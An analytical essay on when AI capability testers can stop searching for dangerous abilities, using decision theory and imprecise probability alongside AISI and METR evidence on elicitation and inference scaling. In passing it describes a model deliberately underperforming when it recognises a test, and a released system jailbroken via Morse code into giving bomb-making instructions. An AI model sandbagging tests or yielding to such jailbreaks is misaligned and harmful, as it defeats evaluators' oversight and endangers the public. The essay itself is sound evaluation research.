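# Worst-case stopping rules for AI capability testing when no upper limit on hidden capability is credible

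## Deciding when to stop searching for a dangerous capability

Under a worst-case stopping rule, testers searching for dangerous capabilities in an AI model decide when to stop by ranking their options according to how each would turn out under the most pessimistic hypothesis still being considered. Before a company releases a new model, its own staff or a government institute may test whether the model can walk an amateur through making a pathogen or break into a computer network without help. If the testers find such an ability, the model needs safeguards or must be withheld. If they find nothing, the decision is harder, because they could always have tried something else. They can keep testing, or they can stop and either certify that the model lacks the dangerous capability or refuse to certify it.

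Worst-case rules appeal to people who think the stakes are high and the probabilities unknown. But such a rule arguably breaks down if there is no credible limit on what a model might be able to do beyond what testers have seen. Testers could then never certify the model, however many tests failed to find a dangerous capability.

### Elicitation and what a failed test is worth

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for serious risks, lists common techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They give it tools such as a command line or internet access, sample many answers and keep the best, or embed it in a scaffold, which is software that guides it through a task in repeated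 steps. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

These techniques can change the result a great deal. AISI cites research that equates the gains to those from using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes two researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times using techniques that included tool use and step-by-step reasoning. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, the evaluation group METR found that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain tasks.

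Demonstrated capability is what testers have seen a model do under the elicitation tried so far. Latent capability is what the model could do under some elicitation, whether or not anyone has found it. Headroom is the gap between the two. DeepMind's report sets testers the narrower target of finding only the latent capability that a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with comparable effort.

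One clear success proves that a model has a latent capability, whatever earlier tests found. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. A failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the capability, the testers may not have found the right approach, or something in the model's training may make it fail the test despite having the capability.

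Testers also rarely test for the dangerous capability directly. Nobody will let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. DeepMind's report describes an "inability safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to do the harm. In that argument, failure on proxy tasks is evidence of inability but not proof. Success on a proxy task doesn't prove that the model can do the harm either, though the mathematics below treats it as proof. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that confidence in a model's inability rests on assumptions that evaluators should state, such as the assumption that milder precursor abilities will appear early enough for testers to catch them before the dangerous one arrives.

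DeepMind's report finds "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation is enough, because some way of improving a model's performance always remains. One conservative standard would require more quality-weighted effort than any likely attacker would put in. The report describes this standard as probably too conservative and leaves the question open. Company policies do not always answer it either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework in which the company promises elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities" but makes no empirical case that its tests are comprehensive enough.

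### The price of another day of testing

The statistician Abraham Wald gave problems of this kind their mathematical form in the 1940s. A decision maker does not know which of two states the world is in, and can either act now or pay to learn more first. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, study a version in which information comes as a single breakthrough that can happen in only one of the states. Their examples are a biotech executive looking for proof that a drug works and a theorist trying to prove a theorem. Their interest is in how unknown probabilities distort the search, which they find can run too long or end too soon. Capability testing fits the same template, since a success is conclusive and the lack of one is only suggestive. The adaptation needs five symbols:

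- p is the probability, before testing, that the model has the dangerous capability.
- λ is the discovery rate: the chance per day that elicitation reveals the capability, if the model has it.
- c is the cost of a day of testing, including the cost of delay.
- L is the loss from certifying a dangerous model.
- B is the loss from refusing, mainly the benefits that people forgo. It is smaller than L.

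Certifying a safe model incurs no loss, and the evaluator refuses a model immediately after discovering the dangerous capability. Refusal incurs a loss of B whether or not the model is dangerous, whereas Auster and colleagues let the payoff from each action depend on the state. For worst-case reasoning, this simplification means that the evaluator never does better when the model is dangerous than when it is safe, whichever final decision they make.

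Suppose t days pass without a discovery. A safe model produces that result with certainty. A dangerous one produces it with probability e^(−λt), the chance that an event arriving at rate λ has not yet arrived. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability of danger:

p(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

The same result is easier to read in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

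p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = [p / (1 − p)] · e^(−λt)

Each day of failed searching reduces the odds of danger by the same factor. At λ = 0.1, a week of failure roughly halves them. The formula assumes that the evaluator knows λ and that λ stays constant. If testers try their best ideas first, λ will probably fall over time, and assuming it is constant will make continued failure seem more reassuring than it should.

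An evaluator with a single prior probability can now compare the price of a little more testing with its value. Over a short interval dt, testing costs c·dt. With probability λp·dt it reveals a danger that the evaluator would otherwise have certified, which turns a loss of L into a loss of B. Testing is worth its price as long as λp(L − B) is greater than c, so the evaluator should stop and certify when the probability of danger falls to

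p* = c / (λ(L − B))

The evaluator needs to look only one step ahead, because each failure lowers p and so makes the next day of testing worth less than the last. Auster and colleagues solve the full problem and arrive at the same threshold. If the initial probability of danger is above a second, upper threshold, the likely benefit of searching is too small to justify it, and the evaluator should refuse at once.

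Many evaluators would sooner fix a tolerance than put a price on catastrophe. They decide to certify once the probability of danger falls to some small number ε. Setting p(t) equal to ε in the odds formula gives the time this takes:

t = (1/λ) · ln[ (p / (1 − p)) · ((1 − ε) / ε) ]

With a prior of p = 0.2, a discovery rate of λ = 0.1 per day and a tolerance of 1%, the odds of danger have to fall from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of 24.75. The natural logarithm of 24.75 is about 3.21, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 32 days. If the model is dangerous, elicitation has a 96% chance of showing it by then.

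The cost-based rule also recommends a tolerance of 1% for some sets of costs. Suppose a day of testing costs 1 unit, refusing a model costs 100 and certifying a dangerous one costs 1,100. Then p* = 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Certifying this model untested would cost 220 units on average, and refusing it untested would cost 100. Testing it for up to 32 days, then certifying it if nothing turns up, lowers the expected cost to about 56, including the testing. With these costs, the evaluator should refuse without testing only if the prior is above about 76%.

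The 32 days depend on both inputs, though not equally. These are the days of unbroken failure needed to reach a 1% probability of danger:

| Prior probability of danger | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 321 | 3,209 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 460 | 4,595 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 679 | 6,792 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 919 | 9,190 |

The required testing time grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so it rises slowly as the prior becomes more pessimistic. A lower discovery rate lengthens testing much more, and at λ = 0.001 an evaluator who starts at 0.2 needs almost nine years. If p is exactly 1 or λ is 0, no amount of time is enough. Under the cost-based rule, with λ = 0.01 and the same prices, p* rises to 10%, which is above B/L (about 9%), the probability below which certifying beats refusing. Testing is therefore never worth its cost, and an evaluator with a prior of 0.2 refuses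 on the first day.

### Choosing without a single prior

All of this assumes the evaluator can assign values to p and λ. For a new model with unfamiliar abilities, an evaluator may have no good reason to prefer a prior of 0.2 to one of 0.05 or 0.6, and the table shows how much the result can depend on these inputs.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard illustration of this predicament. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but the subject isn't told the mix in urn B. The subject wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random from either urn. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability can explain that pattern. Preferring to bet on black in urn A implies a belief that black has a probability below one half in urn B, and preferring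 to bet on red in urn A implies the same for red, yet the two probabilities must add up to 1. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg nevertheless considered such behaviour deliberate and orderly, and held that a simple decision rule could describe it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave one such rule a foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They suggest that the subject has too little information about urn B to form a single prior, so she considers a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if following this rule. The most distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which says that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either, because mixing hedges. The result, published as a journal article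 in 1989, has made worst-case choice respectable in decision theory, so an evaluator who refuses to name one prior is not simply confused.

Refusing to name an exact probability is also arguably the right thing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who argues that people who settle on a determinate probability for every hypothesis are not "giving evidence its due". On his view, the demand for precision is at fault, and even a person with unlimited powers of calculation would not be justified in naming an exact figure from thin evidence.

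An evaluator's ambiguity set is the set of probability distributions they are unwilling to rule out. An event's upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. For example, another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so its upper probability is 2/3. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst expected outcome over the ambiguity set is best. It favours a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix, over a bet on blue, which might have no chance of winning. The evidence limits the ambiguity set here, but if it allowed every probability between 0 and 1, as it might for urn B, the evaluator's beliefs would be vacuous.

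The usual way to update the set on new evidence, which Auster and colleagues also follow, is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set as a committee whose members each hold one probability function. Suppose the members agree on a discovery rate of 0.1 per day, but their priors for danger range from 5% to 50%. After 32 days of testing without finding the capability, the lowest probability of danger is about 0.2% and the highest is about 4%. By day 46 the highest has fallen to 1%, and an evaluator who needs every member to be within that tolerance can certify. This worst-case standard requires two more weeks of testing than a single prior of 20% would.

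The stopping rule works because its set of beliefs includes a most pessimistic one, which can still change when tests fail to find the dangerous capability. A rule without this property may be degenerate, meaning that no number of failed tests can lead to certifying a model. A degenerate rule either never stops testing or gives the same decision as if no test had taken place.

### The degeneracy argument

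The argument that maximin becomes degenerate in capability testing has four premises, the last of which follows from the others:

1. No credible upper limit exists. Nothing that evaluators know about a model credibly caps its headroom. However much elicitation they have tried, the ambiguity set still contains a distribution that gives high probability to a dangerous capability which that elicitation would have missed.
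2. Failed tests therefore leave the worst case standing. If the capability is out of reach of the tests, failure was as certain as it would have been with a safe model. Observing failure then gives no reason to lower the upper probability of danger.
3. The rule depends only on the worst case. Maximin compares certifying, refusing and further testing by their worst expected outcomes over the set. The other distributions have no influence on the choice, however numerous they are or however well they fit the evidence.
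4. So failed tests never earn certification. If the worst case was bad enough to block certification before the first test, it blocks it after any number of failures.

In the notation of the stopping problem, certifying has a worst expected loss of L times the upper probability of danger, and refusing has a loss of B. Under maximin, certifying can be better than refusing only if the upper probability is below B/L, which is about 9% with the values used above. According to the argument, the upper probability starts above that threshold, and no number of failed attempts to find the capability brings it down. Premise 1 is the only claim in the argument about AI models themselves, and whether it is true depends on what evaluators can learn about headroom.

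## Whether any upper limit on a model's hidden capability is credible

The claim that nothing credibly limits what an AI model might be hiding can mean four different things:

- Capability has no limit at all.
- Capability has a limit, but nobody knows where it is.
- Evaluators know a limit, but it is too high to rule out anything dangerous.
- The score on a test has a limit, because a success rate cannot pass 100%, but the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve may be far beyond what the test measures.

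A model's capability has an upper limit if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its computing budget are fixed. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^N different texts that are N tokens long, so the number of prompts that fit into a fixed budget is huge but finite. For any task that worries the evaluator, some prompt must therefore do at least as well as every other. Capability still has a limit if fine-tuning changes the weights, because computers store weights with limited precision and a model of a given size has only finitely many possible settings. However, the best of those settings might be far more capable than the model under test.

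Counting the possible texts gives evaluators a maximum, but it helps them very little, because those texts include everything that fits the budget, even working instructions for a pathogen if they are short enough. A useful limit would have to be based on what the model has a realistic probability of writing, and establishing that takes either an understanding of its inner workings or a great deal of testing.

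Premise 1 of the degeneracy argument holds even if the model's capability is limited, as long as evaluators cannot show that the limit is below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. They may not know the limit, or the only one they can prove may be too high. An evaluator could certify a model only up to a stated budget, but relying on that budget assumes that attackers won't spend more, and they may be willing to.

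### What larger budgets reveal

Until late 2025, giving models more tokens or turns rarely improved their results much in cybersecurity tests. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and their success rates soon levelled off. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the AI security company Irregular, found that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical. The two organisations ran some of their private tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, and both let models condense their earlier work so they could continue past their normal memory limit. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

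The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each further 25-fold increase also added 25 points, the model would reach 55% with 1.25 billion tokens and 80% with about 31 billion. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Even at $60 per 50 million tokens, an attempt using 31 billion would cost less than $40,000, which a well-funded attacker could afford. The trend must flatten before the success rate passes 100%, but the measurements don't show where.

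In June 2026, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of those attempts it learned after each submission whether its answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table compares the largest budget evaluators typically use with the study's budget. A curve counts as still rising if a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point at the rate measured near the limit.

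| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two |
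| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

Individual models differ widely from the averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath average is based on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

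The other two models levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed unable to get any further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, already completed most of the 32 steps. A flat curve can therefore mean that a weak model has reached its limit or that a strong one has little of the test left to solve.

Newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, converts the cybersecurity results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released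 over the previous year, the estimated trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who always tests with the same modest budget may therefore miss more capability with each generation, though newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it probably extrapolates beyond any task the models attempted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the length of the longest task in the suite as 12 hours. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

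A plausible reason that token budgets limit measured capability is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose nearly in proportion to the time a human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long one took millions. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so some of the limit that testers observe comes from their own budget. As tokens get cheaper, attackers will be able to afford more of the tasks that the testers' budget cut off.

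Evaluators could raise the budget until the score stops improving and treat that score as the model's limit, but METR points out in a July 2026 note on capability metrics that such a measure "will not be well-defined if the score function never plateaus". In practice, evaluators set the budget at the highest level they consider reasonable. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations already need hundreds of millions of tokens, and the institute is trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

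### Where the gains run out

HealthBench is the clearest case against the premise that no upper limit is credible. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, even though the study allowed 10 million. If scores levelled off like this on every test, evaluators could argue that more computing would reveal little more capability.

But the models did not use all 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were essentially the same, and this stopped more than 99% of HealthBench attempts. The models apparently could not produce more new answers within a single long session. When the researchers divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as passed if any attempt succeeded, the average pass rate rose from 0.50 to 0.78. The plateau was therefore a limit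 on one way of using the models. However, the higher figure overstates how well the models would perform in practice, because a user with ten answers has to know which one is good.

That difficulty may explain much of the difference between subjects. According to AISI, more computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and may help less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. The June study partly supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. Feedback made no clear difference to eventual success on HealthBench, so a lack of feedback alone probably doesn't explain the plateau there.

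Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, and reports that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for frontier models. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that early reasoning models stopped benefiting from extra computing at about the maximum they had used per task in training, whereas some recent models keep improving well past that point. He expects the limit on useful computing to be extremely high or absent in many cases. Outsiders usually don't know how much computing a model used per task in training, so they can't easily tell which kind of model they are testing.

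*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes efficiently or making code run faster, with up to 100 million tokens per problem. All four kept finding better solutions, but their progress slowed. The paper compares their pace with that of a simple strategy, which is to start afresh many times and keep the best result. If one group of n fresh attempts competes with another group of m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first group wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so ten times as many attempts always add 400 points. Several agents beat this rate at small budgets, but all four fell below it at the largest ones.

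An Elo rating can keep rising while solutions barely improve, because it depends only on which solution is better, not by how much. Steady Elo gains are therefore compatible with a fixed ceiling on the harm a model could do. However, the slowdown in the agents' progress doesn't show where that ceiling is. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions gained 264 points over a single long session, so part of the slowdown came from how the agents used their tokens. On a programming contest problem, the best human contestants overtook the agents after several days, which shows that better solutions existed.

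The best statistical evidence for a ceiling comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed research team. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task, with feedback along the way. The average score after time t closely followed an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the score the curve approaches but never passes, t_mid is the time taken to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score climbs. This curve had a typical error of 0.39 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.72 for a line that rises with the logarithm of time. The fit also held in smaller trials lasting up to 72 hours. An evaluator could read S_max as an estimate of how much the model can ultimately do.

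That reading has two problems. Scores on a 100-point scale must level off eventually, whatever the model could do on harder tasks. The smooth curve also appears only when *EdgeBench* averages over many tasks. Scores on individual tasks sometimes stay flat for a long time and then jump. Someone testing for a single dangerous capability therefore can't use a ceiling on the average score to determine whether such a jump is coming.

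### When the test runs out first

A perfect score sets no limit on the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve. In AISI's cybersecurity suite, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The institute caps the budget at this low level for these measurements because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate time horizons. The cap makes models easier to compare, but it also understates what they can do.

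METR has the same problem with software tasks. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR staff member, cites this example and reports that the same model also saturated Anthropic's own tests. To determine whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers, who said it could not.

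Harder tests can restore some of the lost range. The post estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but its report on them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests of judgment may therefore still show what a model can't do, at least under the elicitation METR used.

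Success rates also make important differences near 100% look small. METR's note suggests converting a success rate p into −log₁₀(1 − p), which counts the "nines" of reliability. A rate of 90% becomes 1, 99% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3, and the scale has no maximum. An attack that requires 100 steps in a row, each with a 99% chance of success, works about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 90% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore make a large difference to the whole attack.

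### Better tools and further training

Better tools, like more tokens, can draw out additional capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better tools built by another team, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Treating the original 5% as an upper limit would have understated the model's capability by a factor of 20.

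The model may also change after testing. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later version from the same model's training) completed two simulated network attacks, including one that no model had solved before. A checkpoint with different weights is strictly a different model, and testers can examine it separately. Fine-tuning by users is harder to allow for if the weights are public or stolen, because nobody can test every modified version in advance. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

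Barnett and Thiergart, who also wrote *Declare and Justify*, conclude that evaluations based on observed behaviour can't establish upper limits on capability, but they distinguish misuse from autonomous action. For misuse, as in DeepMind's report, only what human attackers could elicit matters, so if evaluators with better access and more skill fail to elicit a capability, that can in principle justify confidence that attackers would fail too. A misaligned model acting on its own might use capabilities that no human had found, so outperforming human attackers would not be enough.

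### How much of the premise survives

In cybersecurity, the evidence supports the version of the premise in which a limit exists but nobody knows where it is. Performance on AISI's narrow tasks was still improving at budgets of 50 million tokens, and many of the tests that might have revealed a limit are now too easy for the best models. Command-line work and advanced mathematics show a similar pattern, though the mathematical evidence comes from few problems and some models levelled off. On SWE-Bench Pro, gains beyond the usual budget were tiny, which makes a limit more credible there for the kind of elicitation the researchers tried.

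The case against a credible upper limit is weaker where models can't readily check their work. Evaluators might take the plateau in HealthBench scores seriously if they could also show that attackers couldn't pick the best of many answers. Neither AISI study tested the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen. Laboratory feedback is slow and expensive, so extra tokens may add less there than in hacking, but results from medical conversations are a poor basis for limiting estimates of biological weapons capability.

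Even the cybersecurity results don't show that a large amount of hidden capability is likely. In the March study, only about 8% of tasks were first solved between 10 million and 50 million tokens, and each further gain takes exponentially more tokens. The results can't rule out the pessimistic distribution that premise 1 requires, but they provide little evidence for it. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to accept if evaluators must keep every hypothesis they can't refute than if they may keep only those with some support.

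## Why failed elicitation cannot lower the worst case

Premise 2 of the degeneracy argument, that failed tests do not lower the worst case, is about inference rather than choice. In the earlier committee example, 46 days of failure did bring even the most pessimistic member down to 1%, but only because no member's prior was above 50% and everyone accepted the discovery rate of 0.1 per day. Removing either restriction stops the upper probability from falling at all.

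### Two ways to make the upper probability immovable

Suppose everyone still agrees that λ is 0.1, but the prior can be anything below 1. Each day of failure lowers every probability in the set. However, for any probability q below 1, the set contains a prior that has fallen exactly to q after t days:

p = q·e^(λt) / (q·e^(λt) + 1 − q)

For example, a probability that starts at about 0.9999995 falls to 0.99 after 100 days of failed elicitation. Another year of failure would bring it close to zero, but the set contains higher priors that would have fallen only to 0.99 by then. The upper probability starts at 1 and stays there after any number of failures.

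Suppose instead that no prior is above 0.5, but λ can be any positive number. If λ is 0.0001, 100 days of failure lower a prior of 0.5 only to 0.4975. If λ is 0.000001, 10,000 days of failure lower it by the same amount. However long testing lasts, some λ in the set keeps the probability of danger arbitrarily close to 0.5, so the upper probability stays at 0.5.

The table gives the upper probability of danger after continued failure for four sets of beliefs.

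| Priors allowed | Discovery rates allowed | Start | 46 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0.1 only | 50% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Up to 0.5 | 0.001 or more | 50% | 49% | 41% | 2.5% |
| Anything below 1 | 0.1 only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 0.5 | Anything above 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last two rows, for each prior and each discovery rate in the set, some number of days of failed elicitation would bring the probability of danger below 1%. But no single number of days works for all of them, so the upper probability does not fall.

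An unknown discovery rate is the more serious problem for evaluators because it requires much less ignorance. It can arise even if losses are finite and the evaluator is sure that the prior probability of danger was at most one half. The losses assumed earlier put the threshold for certifying at about 9%, so if λ might be arbitrarily low, certification would be blocked permanently even with the prior capped at 10%.

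A very low λ is also plausible. Testers who had never thought of Morse code could have spent years on other prompts without getting bomb-making instructions from the system that gave them out in Morse. A model that recognises tests and deliberately fails them might have a discovery rate of almost zero under any test method. These examples show only that λ can be low in particular cases, not that no lower limit is credible. But a lower limit has to be fairly high to be useful. If λ is known to be at least 0.001, the upper probability still takes more than 12 years to fall to 1%.

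### Total ignorance

Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of imprecise probability, proved in 1991 that the problem with unrestricted priors does not depend on the details of the stopping model. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) summarise his result that vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs, whatever the type or amount of data.

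The proof is short when there are two hypotheses, danger and safety. Let the data have probability a if the model is dangerous and b if it is safe, with both above zero. A prior that gives danger a probability of 1 − d and safety a probability of d leads to posterior odds of danger of

[(1 − d) / d] · (a / b)

The data fix the ratio a/b, which may be tiny. But vacuous beliefs include priors with d arbitrarily close to 0, and the odds grow without limit as d shrinks, so the upper probability of danger is still 1. Similarly, the lower probability is still 0 because d can be arbitrarily close to 1.

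This proof assumes that the set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty and that the data are possible under both hypotheses, as failed elicitation is. It also assumes that the evaluator updates by the generalized Bayes rule, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set.

An evaluator could reject the last assumption. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares three rules for updating sets of probabilities. It shows that an evaluator who starts without prior information can't learn anything using the generalized Bayes rule or the Geometric rule, however strong the data. The third, Dempster's rule, divides the highest probability that any member of the set gives to danger and failed tests together by the highest probability that any member gives to failed tests. In the stopping model with unrestricted priors and a known λ, the result is e^(−λt),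 which falls to 1% after 46 days at λ = 0.1.

Dempster's rule doesn't help if λ is unknown. With priors up to 0.5 and λ arbitrarily close to 0, the highest probability of danger and failure together is 0.5, and the highest probability of failure is 1, so the rule returns 0.5 on every day of testing. Even where the rule does help, an evaluator would need a reason to choose it over the other two. Gong and Meng find that the three rules often lead to incompatible conclusions and that choosing among them takes judgment.

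### Near-ignorance and imperfect tests

Walley proposed near-ignorance as a way around his own theorem. Near-ignorant beliefs are vacuous about the questions of interest but not about everything, and the remaining structure allows learning. The best-known example is the imprecise Dirichlet model. Suppose a doctor wants the probability that the next patient has a disease, and doesn't know how common it is. Each prior in the model acts like data from s imaginary patients, of whom a fraction f were ill. The number s is fixed, often at 2, while f can be anything between 0 and 1. So before the doctor sees any real patients, the probability that the next one is ill can be anything between 0 and 1.

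The prior is equivalent to s imaginary patients, a fraction f of whom are ill. After n real patients, a of whom were ill, the probability that the next patient is ill is (a + sf)/(n + s). With s = 2 and 98 healthy patients, it lies between 0 and 2%, depending on f. The real patients quickly outnumber the imaginary ones, so even the most pessimistic prior soon has little effect.

Piatti and colleagues proved that this escape usually fails when the doctor can't observe the disease directly and has to rely on a test. In their example, the test is sometimes positive for healthy patients and sometimes negative for ill ones, and the doctor knows both error rates. As long as neither rate is zero, the probability that the next patient is ill still ranges from 0 to 1, however small the rates are and however many patients take the test.

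The general theorem requires that the observed data have a positive probability whatever the true share of ill patients, and that this probability change continuously with the share. Suppose the test misses the disease with probability m, and n patients in a row test negative. If everyone were ill, this would happen with probability m^n, which is tiny but not zero. A near-ignorance set contains priors concentrated ever more tightly around the hypothesis that everyone is ill, so for any positive m^n, some prior is concentrated enough to outweigh it. A doctor with that prior attributes every negative result to test error. If the test were perfect, a single negative result would refute the hypothesis whatever the prior.

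An earlier paper, *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005), shows how abrupt the change is. After two observations of the same kind, with s = 2, the probability that the next case is also of that kind lies between 50% and 100% if observation is perfect, but between 0 and 100% if the error rate is anything above zero. In another example, the error rate is 20% and the data correspond to 12 positive and 23 negative results. Plotted against f, the probability of illness appears to rise no higher than about 34%. It actually climbs to 100%, but this is visible only when the plot is magnified for values of f above 0.99999. The range is still 0 to 100% when the doctor has only a continuous probability distribution for the error rate.

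The closest match in capability testing is a collection of dangerous tasks given to one model. The model either can or can't do each task, but testers see only whether it succeeds under the elicitation they tried. Unlike a positive medical test, a success is conclusive, but this doesn't lower the upper probability. For the imprecise Dirichlet model, Piatti and colleagues show that the upper probability stays at 1 as long as a case of the dangerous kind can produce every possible test result. A model can succeed or fail at a task it is capable of doing, so failures leave the upper probability at 1, while one success raises the lower probability above 0. If a model fails 98 tasks, the upper probability that it could do the next one is 2% with perfect elicitation, but 100% if elicitation has even a 1% chance of missing an ability.

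The match is imperfect in other ways. The theorem treats tasks as random draws and errors as independent, but one undiscovered technique might enable the model to do every task. It also assumes known error rates, which testers rarely have. And if the question is whether the model has one particular capability, there is no collection of cases to learn from. Near-ignorance about that question means allowing priors up to 1, so Walley's theorem covers it.

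Testers could lower the worst case after failed elicitation only if their methods had exactly zero chance of missing the capability. More precisely, they would need to observe something that a dangerous model could not have produced. A failed test doesn't meet this condition, because better tools or larger budgets have often turned failures into successes.

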